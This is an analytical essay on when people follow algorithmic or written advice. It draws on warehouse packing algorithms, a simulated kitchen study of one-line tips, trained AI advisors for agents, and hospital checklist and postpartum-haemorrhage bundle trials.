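Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which orders workers would move to a larger box. When the predicted chance was above 50%, their new algorithm prescribed a larger box from the start. In a two-week trial in 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, they randomly assigned each order to the original algorithm or the new one.

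For the targeted packages, the new algorithm reduced the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, estimated the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year. The time saved is worth more than the cost of any extra cardboard in the larger boxes.

These percentages apply only to the packages that the model flagged, so the average effect across the warehouse must be smaller. The model's predictions were also often wrong. With the original algorithm, workers moved fewer than a third of the flagged orders to a larger box, so the new algorithm gave many orders a larger box than they needed. It still saved time overall. An advisor can evidently benefit from a rough model of the people who carry out its advice when a wrong prediction wastes only some cardboard.

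Nearly a quarter of the flagged orders still went into a larger box than the new algorithm prescribed. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe the change as an ad hoc adjustment, and point out that the aim should be a better overall result rather than higher adherence. A warehouse could get near-perfect adherence by prescribing its largest box for every order.

### When workers are right to overrule

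Some of Alibaba's workers departed from the instructions because they had a better solution. The algorithm ignored whether an item could fold or compress, so workers could sometimes fit an order into a smaller box than prescribed. Sun and colleagues call these departures *information deviations*, as opposed to *complexity deviations*, in which workers are unable or unwilling to carry out the instructions precisely. Their new algorithm targeted only switches to larger boxes and left workers free to choose smaller ones.

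In the adherence model, a mixture of advice and habit can do better than either alone. Suppose that in the treatment example, the follow-ups that led to nothing instead lead to an even better recovery, worth 2 per period. The original advice now returns 0.775 at 50% adherence, compared with 0.50 for habit and 0.55 for full compliance. This is possible only because neither the advice nor the habit is optimal any more. Overruling the best possible plan can't improve the result, so staff can usefully overrule even a very good advisor only when it has missed something, such as the fact that a coat can be folded.

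In the car-parts experiment, merchants' overrides of the tool raised profitability for products whose sales were growing and lowered it for products in decline, probably because the tool had less past data on the growing products. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarizes field research at another large retailer, which similarly found that managers improved forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain. They made forecasts worse when they overrode the model because of pressure from stakeholders or misaligned incentives.

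An organization can try to limit changes to automated advice to cases where they are likely to help. Imdahl describes a system that predicts whether a human planner is likely to improve an automatically generated order. It sent more than 70% of orders through without review and left the rest to the planners. They changed 5.9% of the orders left to them, and 47% of those changes were improvements. That success rate is poor, given that the system selected these orders because a planner might improve them, but review could still be worthwhile if a good change saves more than a bad one costs.

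The alternative is to make people comply, as Amazon is reportedly doing with a warehouse staffing algorithm that managers have been bypassing. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, some managers complained that the algorithm recommended staffing cuts after brief slowdowns that didn't reflect real conditions. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that higher adherence never hurts when the advisor chooses the best advice for that level of adherence, but their proof assumes that the advisor's model of the work is correct. If the managers are right about the algorithm, strict enforcement will prevent their useful corrections as well as their mistakes.

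Harmful overruling may not fade with experience, because people don't always find out whether the advice was right. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite work by de Véricourt and Gurkan on decisions such as whether to take a biopsy, where a doctor learns the truth only after deciding to act. Even a perfectly rational doctor may never find out how accurate the machine's advice is, and may keep overruling it indefinitely. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an algorithm when they had some control over its output. An advisor could therefore let staff decide unimportant details, which would make the plan slightly worse but lead staff to follow the important steps more often.

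### Whether people believe the strategist

Habits and box sizes are fairly small matters, but a strategy asks many people to change their decisions at once, and each has to judge whether the others will. Gans (2025) modelled this in *AI as Strategist*, using the economist Eric Van den Steen's definition of strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices".

In Gans's model, a project involves three decisions, each in the hands of a different manager. The organization earns something for every decision that is right for its market and something more for every pair of decisions that fit together. The strategist investigates one decision and announces what it should be. If the strategist has no authority over that decision, the manager follows the announcement with probability $\rho$ and otherwise relies on personal judgment. If the strategist is right with probability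 $\nu_S$ and the manager with probability $\nu_P$, the chance of a correct decision is

$$\rho\,\nu_S + (1-\rho)\,\nu_P.$$

A less accurate strategist can be more useful if they persuade the manager more often. Suppose the manager alone would be right 60% of the time. A strategist who is right 90% of the time but persuades the manager only 30% of the time raises that to 69%. One who is right 75% of the time but persuades the manager 90% of the time raises it to 73.5%.

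Formal authority over the decision would give the better strategist the full 90%. The gain from authority is $(1-\rho)(\nu_S-\nu_P)$, so it is largest when the strategist is much more accurate than the manager and the manager rarely follows advice.

Gans uses $\rho$ both for the chance that a manager already shares the strategist's view and for the chance that the manager follows the announcement. These have different effects. A manager who already agrees would have made the same choice without advice, so advice improves a manager's decision only if it changes the manager's mind. Shared beliefs are valuable mainly for coordination. Suppose the strategist announces that a company will sell to the luxury market, which requires high-quality production in small batches. The production manager has little reason to reorganize the factory unless the marketing manager seems likely to follow the announcement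 too.

Gans assumes that an AI strategist would be stronger where data is plentiful and weaker where decisions depend on intuition, and calls this assumption a caricature. Under it, AI needs the least authority where its analysis is best, because managers can check its recommendations against results and come to trust them. The paper is a thought experiment without data, and its conclusion depends on whether managers can recognize good analysis, which some of the merchants and doctors described above apparently could not do.

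In a later article for managers, Gans suggests giving an AI system formal control over some decisions at first and relaxing that control as the system builds a track record. He also recommends having people translate its conclusions into terms that colleagues find convincing. An advisor that can only answer questions has no formal control, so it would have to earn trust another way. It could begin with recommendations that staff can verify quickly, even if a different first step would be more valuable, and leave plans that require trust until staff have some reason to trust it.

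## Short rules distilled from an optimal policy

An advisor that doubts people will follow a whole plan can ask them to follow just one piece of it. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) tested how well this works in a simulated kitchen in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*. They posted a first draft, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, in 2021, and *Management Science* printed the final version in 2026.

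The participants, workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, had to serve four burgers as quickly as possible by assigning tasks to virtual staff. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the staff work at different speeds:

| Time steps needed | Chef | Sous-chef | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopping | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooking | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Plating | 6 | 2 | 1 |

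Players learn these speeds only by assigning the tasks. When a free worker is badly suited to the only available task, the player has to decide whether to assign it anyway or leave the worker idle until a better one comes up.

In the normal kitchen, 1,317 people played three rounds with all three workers. In the disrupted kitchen, 1,011 people played two such rounds and then four more without the chef. The fastest possible times are 20 steps with the chef and 34 without. To finish in 34 steps, players must have the server cook two of the four burgers, although cooking is the server's slowest task and they have just learned to avoid giving it to the server.

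The researchers randomly assigned players to see either no tip or one of three one-line tips. One tip came from an algorithm that selects rules by their consequences, another from a simpler algorithm that copies the optimal policy, and the third from a vote among earlier players.

### Selecting a rule by its consequences

The main algorithm starts from recorded games of people playing without tips. A player who takes 38 steps when 34 were possible must have lost four steps somewhere, and the optimal value function $Q^{\pi^*}$ shows which decisions lost them. A rule $\rho$ prescribes an action in certain situations and leaves the player's own choice alone everywhere else. Its score is the average number of lost steps it would have recovered over $k$ recorded games:

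$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t}\left[Q^{\pi^*}(s_{i,t},\rho(s_{i,t})) - Q^{\pi^*}(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\right]$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is the situation at time $t$ of game $i$, $a_{i,t}$ is the action the player took, and $\rho(s_{i,t})$ is the action the rule prescribes. The algorithm tries every candidate rule and keeps the one with the highest score.

A rule that recommends what people already do scores zero, however important the action is. The simpler algorithm favours actions that the optimal policy takes often, whether or not they matter. Suppose players plate differently from the optimal policy in nine games out of ten but waste only a tenth of a step each time, and make a cooking decision that wastes four steps in half of all games. Correcting the plating saves 0.09 steps per game, and correcting the cooking saves 2. An algorithm based only on how often players differ from the optimal policy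 would still choose the plating rule.

The score's weakness is that it assumes following the rule won't lead people into situations they handle worse than the ones they know, as happened to the doctor who started a new treatment and then followed it up from habit. It also ignores the adherence level by assuming that everyone follows the rule. For the disrupted kitchen, the algorithm predicted an average saving of 1.8 steps across all players, but the actual saving was 0.68.

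### What one rule achieved

In the normal kitchen, the algorithm's tip was "chef should never plate". By the last round, 35% of the players who saw it reached the optimum, compared with 24% to 29% in the other conditions. The disrupted kitchen produced a much starker difference. Bastani and colleagues give the average times in the study's *Online Appendix*:

| Tip in the disrupted kitchen | Source of the tip | Average steps, last round | Players reaching 34 steps |
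|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37.82 | under 1% |
| "Server should cook twice" | Selected by consequences | 37.14 | 19% |
| "Server should cook once" | Earlier players' vote | 37.62 | under 1% |
| "Sous-chef should plate twice" | Copied from the optimal policy | 38.37 | under 1% |

The average gain from the best tip is modest. It closed about 18% of the gap between players with no tip and the optimum. It was also very unevenly distributed. If 19% of players finished in 34 steps, the other 81% must have averaged about 37.9, which is no better than playing without a tip. The rule apparently solved the problem for one player in five and did little for the rest. (The players who solved it may have been better than average to begin with, in which case the others gained slightly.)

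These were also fairly capable players. Of the 1,965 people who started the disrupted game, the researchers kept only the 1,011 who followed the instructions, passed an attention check and finished every round within 45 steps. An organization's results usually include all of its staff. The exclusions could also hide some harm, because the averages leave out any players who failed to finish within 45 steps because a tip confused them.

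### A true rule that hurt and a popular one that was wrong

"Sous-chef should plate twice" correctly describes the optimal plan, yet players who saw this tip did worse than players who saw no tip. Plating comes late in the game, after players have lost most of their time on the cooking. Players who learned that the server should cook twice tended to work out the plating for themselves, and they also worked out that the server should chop once, whereas players who saw the plating tip did not work out the cooking.

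The tip's late timing only partly explains why it didn't help. In the normal kitchen, the simpler algorithm chose "chef should chop once", which concerns the opening moves, and that didn't help either. The damaging mistake there was giving the chef six-step plating jobs. An advisor that summarizes its plan by listing the most typical steps could therefore do harm even if every line is true. It would do better to find the decision that the rest of the plan depends on.

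Experience moved earlier players only halfway to the right answer. After finishing their own games, they voted on 13 or 14 candidate tips. For the disrupted kitchen, the list included the right tip, "server should cook twice", but "server should cook once" won with 28% of the votes, and another 24% went to "server should never cook". The same tip won among the top performers.

### Correct advice and acceptable advice

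Players followed the voters' tip more often than the algorithm's. Much of that compliance was habit, since players who saw no tip also often had the server cook once. Compliance with the algorithm's tip started low and more than doubled over the four rounds. One player ignored the tip at first "because it seemed counter intuitive", then tried it after running into trouble and did better. Another did worse with it, tried it again without success and ignored it in the last round.

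Players didn't know where their tip came from, so distrust of machines doesn't explain the slow start. In a pilot study, telling people that the tip came from an AI algorithm made no significant difference, although only 90 people completed it.

Whether counter-intuitive advice is worth giving depends on how often people will repeat the job. In the first two rounds without the chef, players with the algorithm's tip finished less than 0.1 steps ahead of players with the voters' tip, but in the last two rounds they were about 0.4 and 0.5 steps ahead. The correct rule is worth the early resistance for a job that staff will repeat every week, but if they will do the job only once or twice, the acceptable rule is nearly as good and causes less argument. Bastani and colleagues add that some optimal strategies may be too complex for people to work out even with a tip, and that a weaker but more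 intuitive strategy would then be the better recommendation.

Bastani and colleagues also tried to overcome the resistance directly, with another 1,496 people in the disrupted kitchen. They paid some players the maximum bonus for letting the server cook twice in the first two rounds without the chef. This raised compliance in the last round by 18%, well after the payments had stopped, but players finished only 0.4 steps sooner than those who had only seen the tip. Telling players that most of the best performers had adopted the rule raised compliance by 8%, and combining this message with the payment raised it by 13%. Neither the message alone nor the combination detectably changed speed.

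The researchers conclude that people can obey a rule without knowing how to fit the rest of their work around it. That is probably right, but a gain of 0.4 steps is less trivial than they suggest, since the tip itself saved only 0.68 steps. Some of the gain may be luck, though, because it disappeared when they added the message to the payment.

To ease players into the rule, another version of the tip recommended that the server cook once in the first round and twice from then on. By the end, players who saw this version were no more likely to comply than those who had seen the correct tip from the start, so starting with the acceptable rule did not help them adopt the correct one, at least in this game.

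### Restricting the options

People can't ignore advice if the alternatives are unavailable. In the forest-fire game where an AI system blocked poor options, Straitouri and colleagues had the system score every burning square from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and offer the participant only the squares within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the top score. Participants therefore had a choice only when other squares scored nearly as well as the best one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, scores of 1, 0.95, 0.92 and 0 leave three squares to choose from, while scores of 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0 leave only one.

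The researchers tried many margins over 16,000 games and found that the best was close to 0.1. They also designed a search method that tests a few margins, discards the ranges that perform badly and looks more closely at the rest. They used a single margin for every situation and suggest that varying it could improve results further.

Narrowing the options avoids a difficulty that payment didn't solve in the kitchen. Someone who reluctantly lets the server cook still has to decide what the sous-chef should do next, and the tip doesn't help with that. A system that narrows the options would remove the worst choices from later decisions too, but it has to be present at every decision and able to block the alternatives. This could work for a dispatcher who assigns jobs through software, but not for a welder. It also prevents people from overruling the system when they have information it lacks,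 as Alibaba's packers did when an item could fold.

### Training an advisor on its executor's failures

The kitchen algorithm used people's mistakes to choose one rule for everybody. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) trained advisors that also learn from mistakes but write different advice for each task. AI agents, which Koyluoglu left unchanged, carried out the tasks.

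In training, the executor first attempts a set of tasks with known answers, and a strong model writes a note on what went wrong in each failure. Koyluoglu groups these notes into a short list of general strategies and a longer list of specific fixes. The executor then tries each task with each strategy, and a teacher model that can see the answers and results selects the advice that would have helped. Finally, a small model learns to predict that advice from the task alone.

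| Task | Measure | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | Grading criteria met | 52.9% | 56.6% |
| Online shopping | Perfect purchases | 3.8% | 23.2% |
| Database queries | Correct results | 40.0% | 43.1% |
| Expert reports | Checklist items covered | 49.7% | 54.5% |

These advisors have only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the financial one advises an agent built on a much larger model. That agent scored slightly higher with advice than in its high-effort mode, and cost 37% less to run. An advisor evidently can be useful without being more capable than its executor, if it has learned where the executor tends to fail.

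In the shopping task, most of the lost score came from failing to select options such as size and colour. Advice to click the size button labelled "x-large" helped a great deal, although it only repeated the customer's request, while advice to inspect all the option buttons and click the required ones added nothing. A simple text-matching rule that copied the options into the advice improved the score by about as much as the trained advisor did. The financial agent gained mostly from general guidance, such as advice to cover every company named in the question. Koyluoglu suggests that only a strong executor can work out when general guidance applies, though the two agents were also doing very different jobs. The suggestion fits the ABS Group's recommendation of detailed steps for inexperienced mechanics and outlines for experienced ones.

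The advice also introduced many errors. Of the 1,074 database questions, the executor answered about 430 correctly without advice and 463 with it. But 72 correct answers became wrong, so about 105 wrong answers must have become correct, for a net gain of 33. Some answers would have changed anyway, because the executor's output varies from run to run. The new errors usually occurred because the executor applied a fix where it wasn't needed. In one case, it changed "CA" to "California" in a query that was already correct. Advice raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points on simple questions but lowered it by 4.2 on the most challenging ones.

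Longer lists of fixes wouldn't help much. Koyluoglu examined 180 questions that the executor got wrong both with and without advice, and for 94% of them the list already contained a fix for the underlying mistake. Either the advisor didn't choose that fix or the executor didn't apply it properly.

### How much of a plan fits in one line

Bastani and colleagues describe the optimal plan for the kitchen without a chef in eight points. Besides sharing the cooking equally, the player has to give the server one chopping task followed by both cooking tasks, keep the sous-chef chopping at first, and hold back the second cooked burger until the last two are ready. The tip covers one of the eight points. The algorithm originally produced more exact rules, each naming a worker, a task and a particular burger, but players found these too complicated. Bastani and colleagues report in the 2021 draft that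 players in pilot studies couldn't carry out combinations of tips either.

Players therefore had to discover the other seven points for themselves, and the game made this unusually easy. It has no randomness, a round takes a few minutes, and players see exactly how long they took. The researchers chose it so that beginners could work out the best strategy from a few attempts. If results depended on luck or took months to appear, far fewer people would work out the rest of the plan.

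A short rule can accomplish more when the executor already does everything else well. In a further test of the financial agent, Koyluoglu told it on every question to extract figures from the tables in company filings. This fixed instruction raised the share of essential criteria it met from 53.9% to 57.9%, two-thirds of the gain from the trained advisor's tailored guidance, which raised the share to 59.9%.

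An advisor with several short rules also has to choose among them. Picking the best of nine strategies for each database question in hindsight would have raised accuracy by about 11 points, while the trained advisor raised it by 3. A much more capable advisor could presumably get closer to 11 and still give the executor only a line or two at a time. But staff would have to consult it on every case, whereas a kitchen manager can remember the rule that the server should cook twice.

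## Checklists and treatment bundles in hospitals

Hospitals often write down the whole routine because staff can't experiment on patients the way players in the kitchen game, who had learned only one rule, could find the rest of the plan by trial and error. A *checklist* is a list of steps that staff confirm at set points in their work. A *treatment bundle* is a small set of known treatments that staff give together every time a patient meets a defined trigger.

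Four large studies tested such procedures with working hospital staff. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, measured what happened when a whole province adopted such checklists. Semrau and colleagues (2017), in the BetterBirth trial, combined a WHO childbirth checklist with coaching in Uttar Pradesh, India. Gallos, Devall and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Trial of Early Detection and Treatment of Postpartum Hemorrhage*, tested E-MOTIVE, a bundle for heavy bleeding after birth, in Nigeria, Kenya, Tanzania and South Africa.

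| Study | Design | Size | Adherence | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 7,688 patients | Six safety steps all done: 34% before, 57% after | Deaths: 1.5% before, 0.8% after |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 215,711 operations | Most large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% | Deaths: 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not significant) |
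| Semrau and colleagues | Randomized, 120 facilities | 157,145 mothers and babies | Average of 18 practices after two months: 73%, against 42% without coaching | Deaths or severe complications: 15.1%, against 15.3% (not significant) |
| Gallos and colleagues | Randomized, 78 hospitals analysed | 99,659 births | Bundle given: 91%, against 19% with usual care | Severe bleeding, surgery for it or death from it: 1.6%, against 4.3% |

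Adherence is a poor guide to outcomes here. Ontario's hospitals reported nearly perfect compliance but little change in outcomes, while the eight hospitals in the first study completed all the tracked steps for little more than half of their patients, and deaths fell by nearly half. This is partly because the adherence figures measure different things, and partly because staff can carry out a plan without getting the intended result.

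### Three pauses in an operation

The surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three pauses. Before the anaesthetic, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation the patient has agreed to and where on the body it will be, and check for allergies and breathing risks. Before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses then go over what could go wrong, and the team confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour if the operation calls for them. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that nobody has left a sponge or needle inside the patient and that any specimen has the right label.

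The list is a set of checks and contains no new treatment, so its value depends entirely on the errors it catches. Haynes and colleagues' results at individual hospitals show how much this matters.

The largest improvement came at a hospital in a low- or middle-income country, where complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Staff there completed all six tracked safety steps for 0% of patients both before and after the hospital introduced the checklist, and afterwards no patient had an airway assessment that met the standard. But the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. One step that addressed the main cause of harm apparently mattered more than completing the whole list.

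The result at one hospital in a rich country is harder to explain. Staff did all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings may have helped, but the researchers couldn't measure how well staff carried them out. Something else may also have been changing at the hospital. A before-and-after study with no comparison hospitals can't show which explanation is right.

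Haynes and colleagues reply that each hospital's study lasted less than a year, too short for a general trend to cut complications by a third. The result also stayed significant whichever single hospital they left out of the analysis. Without the hospital where infections fell so far, complications still dropped from about 10% to 7%.

### Why Ontario found so little

Ontario's hospitals introduced surgical checklists between 2008 and 2010, and from July 2010 the province required them to report publicly how often they used them. Urbach and colleagues compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted its checklist with three months afterward. The complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%, and no hospital had a significant change in deaths.

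The checklist may still have reduced deaths. The estimated fall in the odds of death was 9%, with an uncertainty range from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the drop of 0.06 percentage points was real, it amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be a worthwhile benefit from a one-page checklist. But the data rule out anything close to the halving recorded at the eight hospitals.

Differences between the patients explain some of the gap. In Ontario 61% went home the same day, compared with about 10% in the earlier study, and one in five procedures was on the eye. Few such patients die, with or without a checklist. Even in the earlier study, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant. But complications at those hospitals did fall significantly, from 10.3% to 7.1%, and there was no comparable fall in Ontario.

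The second explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Lucian Leape of Harvard argued this in an editorial published alongside the Ontario results. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Leape doubted the reported figures and thought the province had made the list compulsory too early. The figures are weak evidence because hospitals reported their own compliance, typically through a coordinator who judged whether the team had completed the list. They also date from the first half of 2013, years after the operations in the study. At the eight original hospitals, which had trained data collectors and a local project leader, staff did all six steps only 57% of the time. It would be surprising if a whole province had done better with less help.

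Leape also argued that three months was too soon to see an effect. This argument is less convincing, because counting in the original study began in the first week of checklist use and the large effect appeared within a few months. Ontario's early adopters also did no better than its late ones, and longer comparison periods gave similar results.

Urbach suspected that the mandate limited the checklists' effect. In HospiMedica's *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, Urbach contrasts hospitals where motivated staff develop their own checklist with hospitals that have one imposed on them. Lack of instruction probably wasn't the problem, since 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some special programme or training to introduce the checklist, though nobody knows how good these were.

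Other studies mostly support the view that it matters whether teams actually use the checklist. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* summarizes work by van Klei, who found that adjusted deaths were 15% lower after a hospital adopted the checklist, and that patients had better outcomes when their teams completed all of it. But teams may skip items when a patient arrives in critical condition, which would make full completion look more protective than it is. The same summary describes a project by Bliss in which adverse events fell from 23.6% to 15.9% with team training alone and to 8.2% when staff also used a checklist.

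Two later studies had better comparisons. In 2015 Haugen and colleagues reported a trial at two Norwegian hospitals, which introduced the checklist to different surgical specialties in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that change was not statistically significant. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary checklist programme, and their death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. The rate at the state's other hospitals didn't fall. This is weaker evidence than the Norwegian trial, because hospitals that volunteer for a programme and finish it may be improving anyway.

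The checklist probably helps when teams actually use it and it corrects an existing problem. In Ontario, teams seem to have made less real use of it and to have had fewer problems for it to correct.

### Better care without fewer deaths

Most of the doubts about the Ontario results don't apply to the BetterBirth trial, which had a randomized control group and independent observers who watched what birth attendants did. The attendants clearly changed their behaviour, but deaths didn't fall.

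Semrau and colleagues matched 120 health facilities in 60 pairs. One facility in each pair received the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist, which covers care from admission to discharge, and eight months of coaching visits. Observers at 15 of the pairs watched nearly 5,000 births and recorded whether attendants followed 18 essential practices. After two months, attendants at the coached facilities followed an average of 72.8% of the practices, compared with 41.7% at the other facilities. At 12 months, four months after coaching ended, the figures were 61.7% and 43.9%.

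Simple arithmetic partly explains why carrying out the plan so much better changed so little. Suppose that doing all 18 practices at every birth would prevent a fifth of the deaths and severe complications that occur when nobody does them. That figure is invented, but hardly pessimistic. Raising adherence from 42% to 73% would then reduce the harm by about 7%, and the smaller gap at 12 months would reduce it by about 4%. The trial could easily have missed either effect, because its range of uncertainty ran from a 17% reduction to an 18% increase.

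An average over 18 practices also doesn't show which of them improved. Washing hands and giving a drug that prevents bleeding count the same in the score, though they prevent different harms in different numbers of women. Some deaths also have causes that a reminder can't fix. An attendant can have a breathing mask ready for the baby, as the checklist requires, without being skilled at using it, or can correctly recognize that a mother needs surgery in a facility with no surgeon.

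In such a case, adherence is an intermediate result, and an advisor that judged its plan by adherence alone would have considered BetterBirth a success.

### A line on a plastic sheet

The E-MOTIVE bundle targets postpartum haemorrhage, the loss of at least 500 mL of blood after birth, which accounts for 27% of maternal deaths worldwide. WHO had recommended effective treatments for years. Yet *Formative research to design an implementation strategy* (Bohren, Lorencatto and colleagues, 2021) cites data from ten countries in which only 26% of women who lost 500 to 600 mL received a drug to treat the bleeding. Even among women who lost 1,000 to 1,100 mL, only 70% did.

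The first difficulty is noticing heavy bleeding. Staff usually judge blood loss by eye, and *FIGO recommendations on objective measurement of blood loss after birth* (Begum, Nieto‐Calvache and colleagues, 2025) reports that they tend to underestimate it by 30% to 50%, with larger errors when the woman loses more. (FIGO is the international federation of obstetricians and gynaecologists.) E-MOTIVE replaced this judgment with a plastic drape under the woman that collects the blood in a funnel marked in millilitres.

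Staff used the marks on the drape to decide when to act. *Clinical care processes for early postpartum haemorrhage diagnosis* (Mammoliti, Althabe and colleagues, 2025) lists three grounds for starting treatment: 500 mL of blood whatever the woman's condition, 300 mL with at least one warning sign such as a pulse above 100, or a clinician's judgment that she needed it. The 300 mL rule was the most common reason in the births observed. The drape lets staff read a line instead of making a hard estimate, though it isn't a true mistake-proofing device. The third ground lets an experienced midwife who sees trouble start treatment before the drape fills.

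Staff were to give the whole treatment within 15 minutes of starting it. They massaged the uterus and gave drugs to make it contract, tranexamic acid to help the blood clot, and intravenous fluids. They also examined the woman to find the source of the bleeding. If this didn't stop the bleeding, they called for more advanced care.

Usual practice was to give one treatment for bleeding, wait to see whether it worked, and then try the next. Each wait adds a decision that a busy person can get wrong while the woman loses blood. The bundle removes those decisions but means that some women get treatment they don't need. For a perfect observer with time to spare, waiting is arguably better because it avoids giving some women unnecessary drugs. One Nigerian midwife still sometimes left out tranexamic acid, reasoning that massage and emptying the bladder might stop the bleeding, and this could well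 have been right for those patients.

Four further measures were there to make the plan work on an ordinary ward:

- A trolley or carrying case held the supplies in one place, except for the main drug, oxytocin, which has to stay in a refrigerator.
- Staff trained on their own ward by acting out emergencies.
- Local champions, who were midwives and doctors at the hospital, reminded colleagues to use the bundle and showed them how.
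- A monthly newsletter gave staff their hospital's own results.

The researchers developed these by working with hospital staff. Akter, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Detection and management of postpartum haemorrhage*, interviewed 45 staff at nine hospitals and found that most had received no training on haemorrhage at work in the previous five years. The team then held workshops with staff and tried the package at three hospitals in each country before the trial began. This preparation served roughly the same purpose as the chess engines' model of their weaker partner's mistakes.

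### Detection multiplied by treatment

Gallos and colleagues first recorded seven months of usual care. They then randomly assigned 80 hospitals, allowed two months for training and compared the two groups for another seven months. Two hospitals, one from each group, dropped out because they had joined a conflicting programme.

Severe bleeding, surgery to stop it, or death from it occurred in 1.6% of births with E-MOTIVE and 4.3% with usual care, a 60% reduction after adjustment for differences between the groups. In the E-MOTIVE hospitals, the rate kept falling over the seven months, from 3.8% to 1.1%. Transfusions for bleeding were also less common with E-MOTIVE (1.2% vs. 1.9%).

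Almost all of this came from severe bleeding. There were 17 deaths with E-MOTIVE and 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a trial of this size. The contrast with BetterBirth is therefore less stark than it looks from the headline results. E-MOTIVE succeeded on an outcome that its treatments affect almost directly, while BetterBirth failed on a much broader one that also counted the deaths of babies.

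What went wrong under usual care becomes clearer when the plan is split into its two stages. Staff at the usual-care hospitals noticed 51% of haemorrhages. Mammoliti, Althabe and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Postpartum Haemorrhage Treatment Initiated?*, watched staff in both groups and found that 36% of women whose haemorrhage somebody had noticed then got the full bundle. Multiplying the two gives 18%, which is close to the 19% that Gallos and colleagues measured. With E-MOTIVE the stages were 93% and 97%, which multiply to 90%, against a measured 91%. (The trial counted only the drugs and fluids as the bundle, and the observers also counted massage and examination, so the match is a little lucky.)

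| | Staff treat as usual (36%) | Staff give the whole bundle (97%) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judge blood loss by eye (51%) | 18% | 50% |
| Staff use the marked drape (93%) | 34% | 90% |

The two mixed cases are hypothetical, but they suggest why neither half of the plan would work nearly as well alone. Consistent with this, an earlier review of research on blood measurement, which Gallos and colleagues cite, found that marked drapes improved detection but had no clear effect on women's health.

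Having the drugs in stock was not enough either. The typical hospital in both groups had oxytocin, tranexamic acid and fluids available 100% of the time. Staff under usual care typically started the first treatment within a minute of noticing the haemorrhage, but often didn't give the rest. Only 47% of the women they treated received tranexamic acid, compared with 99% at E-MOTIVE hospitals. Staff had started every part of the bundle within 20 minutes for 22% of women under usual care and 79% with E-MOTIVE.

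### Who carried it out

Ordinary staff may not have achieved all this alone, because the trial employed its own midwives to weigh the drapes and collect data, and at some hospitals these midwives ended up treating patients. For *Early detection and a treatment bundle strategy for postpartum haemorrhage*, Bohren, Miller and colleagues (2025) had observers watch 2,578 births at the E-MOTIVE hospitals, 295 of them with a haemorrhage.

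| Women with a haemorrhage | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number observed | 75 | 141 | 57 | 22 |
| Trial's midwives started the tranexamic acid | 35% | 65% | 4% | 23% |
| Trolley or case reached the bedside | 92% | 28% | 100% | 91% |
| Woman received every treatment | 99% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Median minutes until the last treatment began | 15 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

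South Africa provides the best test of whether ordinary hospital staff can carry out the plan, because they did nearly all the work there. They gave every treatment to 56 of 57 women, so evidently they can. They were also the slowest, and met the 15-minute target for only 39% of the women who got every treatment. Treatment in Nigeria was twice as fast, but staff there had the most help from the trial's midwives.

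The trolley seems less essential than its designers may have expected. Nigerian teams brought it to the bedside for 28% of women but still gave the full bundle to 95% of all the women, perhaps because the trolley was close enough to fetch supplies from. Staff did say they valued having everything in one place, and some described wards where one trolley had to serve two bleeding women at once. The trial didn't test the trolley, champions, training and newsletter separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

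The drills and the newsletter reached staff unevenly. Only 27% of those surveyed had attended all five practice drills, and 15% had attended none. Most reported getting some feedback on their results, but a few interviewees said they had never seen the newsletter.

### Triggered steps and routine ones

Staff did fall well short on one part of the plan, which was to check every woman four times in the first hour, at 15-minute intervals. Bohren and colleagues found that 88% of women got the first check, 70% the second, 54% the third and 34% the fourth. Mammoliti and colleagues, who counted the same births differently, put the last figure at 48%. Staff blamed heavy workloads, flat batteries in the blood-pressure machines, and other tasks such as stitching tears and helping with breastfeeding.

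The same people who gave every treatment to 97% of bleeding women skipped many of the routine checks on women who seemed well. They probably treated bleeding more reliably because everyone in the room can see that someone must act when blood reaches a line on the drape. Most routine checks find nothing, and skipping one usually has no visible consequence. A surgical checklist is more like a routine check, since teams have to go through it at every operation and at most operations there is nothing to catch. That may be why teams so easily slip into ticking the boxes without doing the checks.

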